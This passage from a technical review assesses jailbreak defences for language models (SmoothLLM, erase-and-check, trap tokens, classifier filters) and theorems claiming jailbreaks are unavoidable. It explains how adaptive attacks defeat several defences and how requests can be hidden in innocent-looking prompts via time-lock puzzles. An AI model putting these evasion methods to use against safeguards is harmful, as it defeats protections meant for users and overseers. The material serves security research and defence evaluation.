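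Most of the traceable jailbreaks came from one attack, which produced 91, all of them traceable. The other four attacks produced 33 in total, of which 18 were traceable. Tracing also flagged 0.23% of harmless inputs on two of the models and 4.95% on Vicuna. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

An attacker who knows about the traps can forbid those tokens. Du and colleagues gave GCG the complete list and up to 4,000 steps, and it never succeeded on Qwen 2.5. This is encouraging, but the result covers one attack on one model, and GCG had succeeded only 28% of the time on that model without the defence. The traps may also not be the main reason for the result. In the ordinary GCG test, every attack failed, but only 20% of the final prompts contained a trap token. The extra training seems to have made the target loss harder to lower in general.

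### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM changes the prompt rather than the model's weights. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix at random usually stopped it from working. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of the whole prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then checks each response for a jailbreak, takes a majority vote, and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

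In their GCG tests, Robey and colleagues checked responses by searching for refusal phrases, so the vote was between refusing and not refusing. The user receives the kind of response that most of the altered copies get, which is an answer for a harmless question and should be a refusal for a jailbreak.

Let α be the probability that an altered copy escapes the attack. If the copies are independent and N is odd, the probability of a safe majority is:

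P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the terms for three, four and five safe copies are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94. Eleven copies raise this to 0.99. But voting helps only if α is above one half. With α = 0.4, a single copy is safe 40% of the time and a majority of five only 32% of the time.

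A guarantee therefore needs a value for α, and Robey and colleagues get one by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable". This means that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change, and succeeds otherwise. Then α is the probability that the random changes hit the suffix at least k times. For a prompt of m characters with s of them in the suffix and c changed at random:

α = Σ C(s, i) × C(m − s, c − i) / C(m, c), for i from k upwards

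The full version also allows for the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. Suppose a prompt has ten characters, five of them in the suffix, and the defence changes two in each copy. If k = 1, α is 35/45, or 0.78, and five copies give a safe majority 92% of the time. If k = 2, α is 10/45, or 0.22, and they give a safe majority only 8% of the time. Because the result depends so much on k, the guarantee is of little use to a developer who doesn't know it.

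Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it doesn't hold. Attack success fell gradually as they changed more characters and never dropped sharply to zero. They replaced the assumption with "(k, ε)-unstable", under which the attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε. The new lower bound on α is the same sum multiplied by 1 − ε, and setting ε to zero recovers the old assumption.

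In their worked case, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24. They accept ε = 0.05 and fit a curve to GCG's success on Llama 2 after k changes:

success ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve falls below 0.05 at k = 6. The probability that at least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix is 0.98, so α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten copies to get a safe majority 95% of the time, but by their formula three copies give one more than 98% of the time.

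The weak point is ε. The fitted curve never goes below 0.013, so it can't support a smaller ε, however many changes are made. The curve is also an average over many suffixes, while the guarantee concerns a single one. If one suffix in 20 survives every change and the other 19 never do, the average is 5%, but that one suffix works in every altered copy, so adding more copies to the vote doesn't help. An attacker would look for such a suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes attackers who adapt in response to the altered copies.

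Experiments show the same dependence on the type of attack. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. A version of GCG that Robey and colleagues adapted to the defence did no better. SmoothLLM only halved the success of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. In Du and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM reduced average success from 53% to 23%, but it reduced AutoDAN's success on Qwen 2.5 only from 61% to 60%. A readable sentence with a few typing errors still means the same thing, so k can be very large.

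The defence can also make responses to harmless prompts slower and less accurate. In Du and colleagues' tests, it added an average delay of 39 seconds. Robey and colleagues found that changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Checking every truncation

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, strengthen the safety filter instead. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. The system refuses if the filter flags any version.

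The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to x, one of the truncations is x itself. Therefore:

If the filter flags x alone, then G(x ⊕ a) = 0 for every suffix a of at most d tokens.

For d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 checks rule out about 10⁹⁰ suffixes. For the requests the proof covers, the formal problem has no solution, regardless of how the attacker searches for a suffix, how fluent the suffix is or what the attacker knows about the defence.

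The share of harmful requests that the procedure is guaranteed to detect depends on the filter. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests with nothing added, so the procedure must detect at least 92% of them no matter which short suffix is added. A small classifier flagged all 120 of its test requests, but it had been trained on other requests from the same collection and may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

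The guarantee does not cover a suffix of 21 tokens or a reworded request. If the procedure deletes tokens only from the end, the guarantee also does not cover a string placed before the request. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to a string inserted anywhere, but the procedure then has to try deleting every length at every starting point, so a 50-token prompt with d = 20 needs up to 1,000 checks. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt, the procedure has to try deleting every small subset of tokens. With the small classifier, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

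More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the 21 checks for d = 20 block 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%, of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured only 2% to 3%, because truncations of one prompt resemble each other, so a filter that passes one will usually pass the rest, and because they had trained the small classifier on truncated harmless prompts. Even so, a large service could hardly refuse 2% of its harmless traffic.

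A faster version checks a random 30% of the truncations. It caught more than 90% of prompts that GCG had optimised against the classifier, while the classifier alone missed every such prompt with 20 added tokens. The random sample often leaves out the truncation that restores x exactly, so the classifier must also have flagged many requests with part of the suffix still attached. Kumar and colleagues can't prove that it always will, so this version has no guarantee.

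### Enforcing a rule of one word

The purple experiments show how much worse a defence can perform than its first tests suggest. Kim and colleagues started with the models that avoided "purple" on every test question after direct preference optimisation, then added further defences. For adversarial training, they attached GCG suffixes to half of the training questions. They also tried three defences that act on the prompt: paraphrasing it with ChatGPT, placing examples of refusals before it, and filtering it by perplexity. They tested each defence with existing suffixes and then with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The table shows how often the system avoided the word, as a range over three models.

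| Added defence | No attack | Existing suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

Three of the four defences looked nearly perfect until the attacker adapted to them, which took only changes to the prompt or another run of GCG. Adversarial training did make attacks harder. On one model, GCG needed a 100-token suffix and 500 steps before the training, and a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps afterwards. A developer who tested only the existing suffixes would have reported complete success.

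All of these are failures of enforcement. An output filter avoids them, but for a real policy it only moves the difficulty to defining which outputs are unacceptable. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with DecodingTrust, a benchmark that uses an automatic toxicity score as its judge. Five models had produced toxic text in 32% to 92% of cases. Blocking every response that the same score flagged reduced the rate to 0% for all five, without lowering their results on a reading test. The benchmark couldn't detect any mistakes in the filter, because the filter and the judge were the same program.

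A worse definition of forbidden output can make a model much less useful. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as the output filter, the definition was enforced perfectly, but the filter rejected 64.3% of Llama 2's answers on the reading test and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. A developer therefore has to report both the rate at which forbidden answers get through and the rate at which harmless answers are blocked.

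Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) confirmed the failure of enforcement with larger adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they bypassed 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. They argue that tests shouldn't limit the attacker's computing power, because a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. That standard is right for a claim that no attack exists, but a company that runs a chatbot may settle for less, since making attacks slow and expensive still stops many attackers.

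### Filters on current systems

Anthropic uses filters to protect its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This version evaluates each response together with the prompt, as the policy D(x, y) requires.

A very small classifier saves computation by working on the activations that Claude has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, which helps make the final decision. False alarms at the first stage therefore use some computing time but don't directly cause refusals.

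Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, and the table compares four designs. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious failures | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
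| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation classifier, then large filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious failures. At the oldest design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a large filter, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

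Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system. Most of that improvement came before the final design, since the oldest design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic. These figures include any real attacks among the traffic, so the rate of false refusals is somewhat lower. The filters cover only a few subjects, and their results don't apply to the rest of the model's policy.

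Outside tests found very large differences between companies' safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, measured what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the gap as hundredfold. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards, found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

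Newer models do better on average but still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its November 2026 reports, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At a 1.4% rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a request succeeds could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

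Any of these systems could lower its attack success by refusing more. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks against various defences on two small open models and found that the benefit depended heavily on the model and the attack. Some defences also substantially increased refusals of harmless requests and reduced quality and speed. They recommend measuring what a defence adds to the model's own refusals, because any defence looks good on a model that already resists the attack. In systems that plan and use tools, they found that a filter could block the final response after earlier steps had already become unsafe.

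False refusals matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are attacks and a filter catches 95 of them. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 harmless prompts, so about 84% of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Public comparisons have begun to measure both kinds of error. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, and on answering harmless ones.

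## Proofs about whether a jailbreak must exist

A guard that refuses every prompt has no jailbreak. Any valid proof that a jailbreak must exist therefore has to exclude such guards, for instance by assuming that the guard lets most harmless prompts through.

A system that refuses everything has no jailbreaks, so a quick test of any impossibility theorem is to check which of its assumptions that system violates. If it violates none, the theorem is either false or not really about jailbreaks.

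### The usefulness condition

Cryptographers usually define what a system should do separately from what an attacker should be unable to make it do. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI, where "completeness" means that a system works as intended when nobody attacks it and "security" means that it withstands attacks. A system that refuses everything is secure but not complete. They also point out that no algorithm can define usefulness. An assistant that answers "What is my next meeting?" with "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. Anyone proving an impossibility theorem must therefore choose a mathematical substitute for usefulness, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

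In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt has a danger score and is safe if that score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and bring every prompt's score below the threshold. The proof assumes that some prompts are unsafe and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

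A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that prompts are the points from 0 to 1, that a prompt's danger score is its position, and that the threshold is 0.5. The usefulness condition requires the wrapper to leave prompts below the threshold unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Since the wrapper can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. Without the usefulness condition, a wrapper could avoid this problem by replacing every prompt with 0.2, which is safe but gives every user the same response.

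In this example the failure is slight, because a wrapper that lowers everything above 0.5 to exactly 0.5 lets through nothing worse than a borderline prompt. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region can stay clearly unsafe, but only if the danger score rises more steeply in some direction than the wrapper can reduce it. A more basic gap is that real prompts are sequences of separate tokens, and an ordinary filter jumps from allowing to blocking. Bhatt and colleagues list blocklists, classifiers, output filters and safety training among the defences that their theorem doesn't cover. In their version for finite sets of prompts, a safe wrapper must give at least two prompts the same rewrite. A filter that replaces every disallowed prompt with one harmless prompt does this by design.

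The theory was checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This rules out mistakes in the deductions, but it can't show that the assumptions describe a real system.

### Bringing out a rare behaviour with a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model alone, without a filter or wrapper. They use a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, and their main result is that a long enough prompt can bring out a bad behaviour if safety training makes it rare but doesn't remove it.

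They treat the model as a probability distribution P over texts and write it as a mixture:

P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

Here s is a text of one or more sentences, P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read anything. For the arithmetic model, P₋ could be the writing of someone who does sums and P₊ the writing of someone who declines to. A prompt then works as evidence about which of them is writing. By Bayes' rule:

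odds of P₋ after reading s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt full of worked sums is far more likely to come from P₋ than from P₊, so it raises the odds of P₋. The model will then probably continue with another sum.

The number of sentences this takes depends on how different the two sources are. Wolf and colleagues assume that, in text written by P₋, each new sentence raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average. A sentence then multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β or more. They also give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ after any prompt. Their theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, with a length of:

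(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] sentences

Suppose log(1/α) is 20, so the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the starting weight a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 to the result.

Common defences don't change this result much. If the developer adds a system prompt, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. If the system generates n responses and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(n)/β more sentences, which is less than half a sentence for n = 100 and β = 10. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller for a pretrained model than for the safety-trained version. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

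The theory was tested on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so the experiment used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The behaviours were attitudes, such as being disagreeable. Text from the disagreeable copy made the chat model disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to the theory's estimate, and a system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but an attitude is easier to pick up from context than a dangerous technical answer.

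A positive probability of bad behaviour isn't enough to guarantee that a prompt can bring it out, though the result is often summarised that way. For example, if a model misbehaves in 1% of its sentences, at random, whatever it has read, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the mixture has to hold for texts of every length. If P₋ always misbehaves, α can be no larger than the probability that the model produces only bad sentences throughout a text. That probability is 10⁻²⁰ for ten sentences and 10⁻⁴⁰ for twenty, so the only α that works for every length is zero.

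The theorem therefore applies only to a model that contains a lasting source of bad behaviour and can switch to it in response to context. This excludes models that always refuse, for which α = 0, and models that ignore their context, but neither kind is of much use. Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture assumption on the grounds that training data comes from many sources that behave differently. This is plausible for a pretrained model, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning preserves a source of bad behaviour for every forbidden request.

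Their set-up also differs from the formal problem. The attacker writes the whole prompt, with no fixed request x, and the theorem covers only the model's next sentence. The set-up includes no guard outside the model, so the theorem can't show that a filter would let the prompt or the response through.

### Rewording a fixed request

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query, so the request stays fixed. This is close to adding a string to x.

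For each prompt, the model assigns probabilities to n possible responses, some of them harmful. A query counts as a jailbreak if it raises the total probability of the harmful responses to at least p. In this report's notation, this means s(x, a) ≥ p, where s(x, a) is the success probability of a single attempt. The threshold p can be very small. If p = 0.001, a string that works once in a thousand attempts counts as a jailbreak.

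The theorem, which Su and colleagues title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns a model drawn at random from those that training might produce. The chance that an attacker can jailbreak it is at least:

1 − γₛ × [1 − Φ(b + ε√(n − 1))]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number b is larger when more of the possible responses are harmful, and ε is how far the attacker can shift the model's output probabilities by changing the query. The quantity γₛ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that is safe by a margin of more than ε, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible outputs.

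If b = 0, n = 1,001 and ε = 0.05, then ε√(n − 1) is 1.58 and Φ(1.58) is 0.943. The chance of a jailbreak is then at least 94% if γₛ = 1 and at least 43% if γₛ = 10. If γₛ = 20, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative. Safety training aims to make γₛ large, so the bound is weakest for the models on which the training worked.

Su and colleagues rule out a system that refuses everything by assuming that the model still gives varied, meaningful responses and that harmful ones remain possible after safety training. They also assume that the attacker can find queries that shift the output by ε towards harm. Experiments with suffixes show that attackers often can, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it, so "unavoidable" is too strong a word for the result.

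The theory did suggest an improvement to training. Developers normally penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, which still gives harmful responses. For harmful requests, Su and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving too far from the responses the earlier version gives when a safety instruction precedes the request. On HarmBench, the average success rate across direct requests and ten attacks fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, a modest gain that doesn't test the theorem.

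### Prompts that a faster filter can't recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a fast filter can protect a slower, more powerful model that the developer doesn't trust. This matters in practice because companies want filters that use much less computation than the model. They require a useful filter to accept nearly all of the innocent, highly varied prompts that some program generates.

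Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that, for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model that no filter can protect if the filter runs much faster than the model. An attacker can easily write prompts that make this model give harmful responses, and the filter can't tell these prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The solution to the one that Ball and colleagues use is the result of squaring a number t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, take n = 7 × 11 = 77, start from 2 and square ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Anyone who knows the primes, such as the puzzle's creator, can use a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024,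 and they can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. This gives the same solution, 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are very large, anyone who doesn't know them must do the t squarings one after another, even with many computers working in parallel.

The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a forbidden request, such as "What is 17 + 25?" The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. The attacker then generates an innocent prompt, using these bits to make the random choices. If the prompt can start with "Please" or "Kindly" with equal probability, and continue with "explain" or "describe", the bits 0 and 1 give "Please describe". The result reads like any other innocent prompt because the generator chose every word in the usual way.

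Ball and colleagues build the model to reverse these steps: it recovers the bits from the words, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the bits from random ones. On nearly all truly innocent prompts, this model behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

"Much faster" here means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some constant below 1. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that is only ten times faster than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, but these require the model to share a secret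 key with the attacker or publish a key for attackers to use.

The theorem proves that at least one model defeats fast filters, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million through a flaw once considered theoretical. The reply is somewhat convincing for a company that filters a model it didn't train and can't inspect. For the theorem to apply to an ordinary chatbot, someone would have to show that the chatbot's model decodes hidden requests of this kind.

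A weaker version of this problem can arise in practice when a jailbreak encodes the request. A filter that can't decode the request has the same disadvantage as one that can't solve the puzzle, although a developer can fix this by teaching the filter to decode it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that can read the model's internal computations, such as Anthropic's activation classifier, because the special model must decrypt the request before answering, and traces of the decrypted request may appear in the activations.

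The paper also proves that output filters can fail. For any model with varied enough outputs, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The construction is the same except that the puzzle is in the response. A response counts as harmful if it contains a puzzle whose solution reveals a harmful message, and neither the model nor the filter can consult this definition directly.

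This makes harm very hard to detect by design. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind outputs with hidden consequences, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. In most jailbreaks, the user wants an answer that they can read, and the filter can read it too unless the user has a key that the filter lacks.

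### A theorem about program length

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the paper in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Gödel proved that if a consistent system of mathematics has a finite set of rules and is strong enough to include arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

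A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million random digits have no program much shorter than the string itself. Chaitin showed that, beyond a certain length, a proof system can't prove that a particular string has no shorter program. Suppose it could prove, for some string x, that every program that prints x is longer than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the string the proof is about. This program has to store the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and the rest might take 10,000 bits. So a program of 10,020 bits would print that string, which contradicts the proof. If the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists.

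Vassilev applies this argument to Γ, the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. So for any n, Γ contains prompts that no program of n bits or fewer can print. For such a prompt x, the unprovable statement is that "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". A program that searches through Γ and all proofs leads to the same contradiction as before, so no checker can verify the statement. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

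The conclusion doesn't follow. The proof shows that a checker can't establish how long a program must be to print x, but a guard doesn't need that length to decide whether to block x. Every x in the proof belongs to a set that Vassilev defines as the prompts the policy blocks.

Suppose the policy is to block any prompt that contains the word "purple". Infinitely many prompts contain it, and some of them need extremely long programs to print, though no checker can prove that they do. Everything in the proof holds, yet a filter that looks for that one word blocks them all. A system that refuses every prompt also satisfies the proof's assumptions, since Γ is then the set of all prompts. The theorem does not require the system to be useful, and it would need that condition to support a conclusion about jailbreaks.

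Another difficulty is that the search program has to go through the prompts in Γ one by one, so the proof assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts. But the guardrails are supposed to be unable to recognise those prompts.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short programs can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but a correct checker shouldn't verify a false statement. With finitely many prompts, a large enough table could also list the correct decision for each, although nobody could build it in practice.

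Vassilev's conclusion may still be true for policies written in ordinary language, where nobody can list the forbidden prompts. Proving it would require an argument about what the guard decides.

NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can be universally robust. The agency recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice even without the theorem, because most of the published defences that researchers tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

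### Directions that lead from refusal to an answer

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the cause inside the network. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space, made up of the embeddings of its tokens, and study what happens when that point moves slightly. Some movements change how harmful the request appears to the model, and others change whether the model leans towards answering or refusing. Ideally, the model's decision would depend only on how harmful the request appears. Chen and colleagues define a refusal-escape direction as a movement that changes the refusal without changing how harmful the request appears.

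The calculation starts with g, the gradient of the model's tendency to answer, and removes the part that affects apparent harm. If a single direction u of length 1 controls apparent harm, what remains is:

r = g − (g · u)u

In two dimensions, let g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). Then r = (0, 4). Moving the prompt by 0.1 along the second axis raises the tendency to answer by about 0.4 without changing how harmful the request appears. If g were (3, 0), r would be zero and there would be no escape direction.

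Chen and colleagues prove that r is the exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some contributions, such as those from the steps that rescale activations, are hard to adjust. The attention layers and the per-token feed-forward layers would have to cancel these contributions near harmful prompts while still producing the right responses to harmless ones.

The claimed trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from a property of analytic functions, which are functions that equal their power series around every point. If two analytic functions agree on a small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region where both are defined. Under the paper's assumptions, the layers' adjustment is an analytic function of the prompt. If it exactly matches what safety requires near harmful prompts, it must follow the same formula near harmless ones. If usefulness requires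 a different adjustment there, the layers can't meet both requirements exactly.

The proof depends on the word "exactly". An analytic function can't be exactly 0 on one region and exactly 1 on another, but it can come close. The function 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is within about two billionths of 0 at x = −1 and of 1 at x = 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the escape directions below some level may be enough in practice. They also haven't proved that the two requirements differ in every model. Their usefulness condition is the requirement for harmless prompts, and a model that always refuses doesn't meet it, so the trade-off doesn't apply to that model.

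Their experiments covered five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five attacks, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. In one experiment, they added blank placeholder tokens to harmful prompts, and an escape direction appeared where there had been none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they defined the harm direction as the gradient at the original prompt, which makes r zero there by construction. The placeholders add new dimensions in which the harm direction is zero, so almost any gradient there will make r nonzero.

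In the other experiment, they moved each harmful prompt in a straight line towards its jailbreak version. Escape directions accounted for most of the shift towards answering, across all the models and attacks. But they had removed only one direction from a space of many thousands of dimensions, so most of the gradient would probably have remained anyway. They recommend comparing successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless changes, which would be a much better test. The points along the line also aren't real text, so an attacker who can only type tokens can't use them.

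### The theorems compared

| Result | What excludes the system that refuses everything | What the proof establishes | Distance from real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Safe prompts must pass unchanged | A continuous wrapper leaves some borderline prompt unchanged | Real prompts are discrete, and filters make jumps |
| Wolf and colleagues | The ill-behaved source must have a positive weight | A long enough prompt brings out that source | There is no filter, and the lasting source is an assumption |
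| Su and colleagues | Responses must stay varied, with harmful ones still possible | A lower bound on the chance that rewording works | The attacker's power is an assumption, and the bound can be empty |
| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | The filter must accept innocent prompts | Some model defeats every much faster filter | The model exists only to decode hidden requests |
| Ball and colleagues, output filters | The filter must accept a harmless model's outputs | Some harm escapes every efficient filter | Harm is hard to detect by definition |
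| Vassilev | Nothing | Some facts about program length have no proof | The proof has no connection to the guard's decision |
| Chen and colleagues | Harmless prompts must get their intended responses | Exact removal of escape directions can conflict with usefulness | Approximate removal may be enough |

### Existence and the cost of a search

A proof that a jailbreak exists wouldn't show that anyone can find it. An attacker could decrypt a message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying all 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, but at a billion keys a second this would take about 10²² years, so the message is safe even though the key exists. Similarly, a jailbreak could take more computation to find than any attacker has, or it could take only an afternoon, and a proof that it exists doesn't establish which.

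Wolf and colleagues come closest to addressing how much searching an attacker must do. Under a further assumption about how much P₋(s)/P₊(s) varies, they prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ succeed. With the values they measured for disagreeable behaviour, β = 20 and a variance of 50 per sentence, and taking log(1/α) = 20 and ε = 0.1 as before, six sentences would be enough for at least 90% of the prompts to work, so the attacker would hardly need to search. The attacker would need access to P₋, though, which nobody can extract from a real model. In their experiment, a fine-tuned copy was a good enough substitute.

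Their assumptions also imply that such a prompt is fluent. Because P is a mixture, P(s) is at least α × P₋(s). For a prompt of k tokens, this gives:

perplexity under P ≤ perplexity under P₋ × (1/α)^(1/k)

With log(1/α) = 20 and 100 tokens, the last factor is e^0.2, or 1.22. So a prompt that is ordinary text for the ill-behaved source is almost as ordinary for the whole model, and a perplexity limit probably wouldn't stop it. This holds only if the mixture describes the model, and the prompt must still get past any filter that checks its meaning. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' construction are also fluent and quick to write, but they work only on the specially built model.

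These results are compatible with the certificates that rule out every short suffix, because Wolf and colleagues' prompts are several sentences long and their framework has no filter.

A developer would most like to have a lower bound on the work needed to find an admissible string for a particular model. Villa and colleagues explain that cryptographers get such guarantees by showing that anyone who could break a system efficiently could also solve a well-studied problem that people believe to be hard. A comparable guarantee against jailbreaks would have to connect the search for a string to such a problem.
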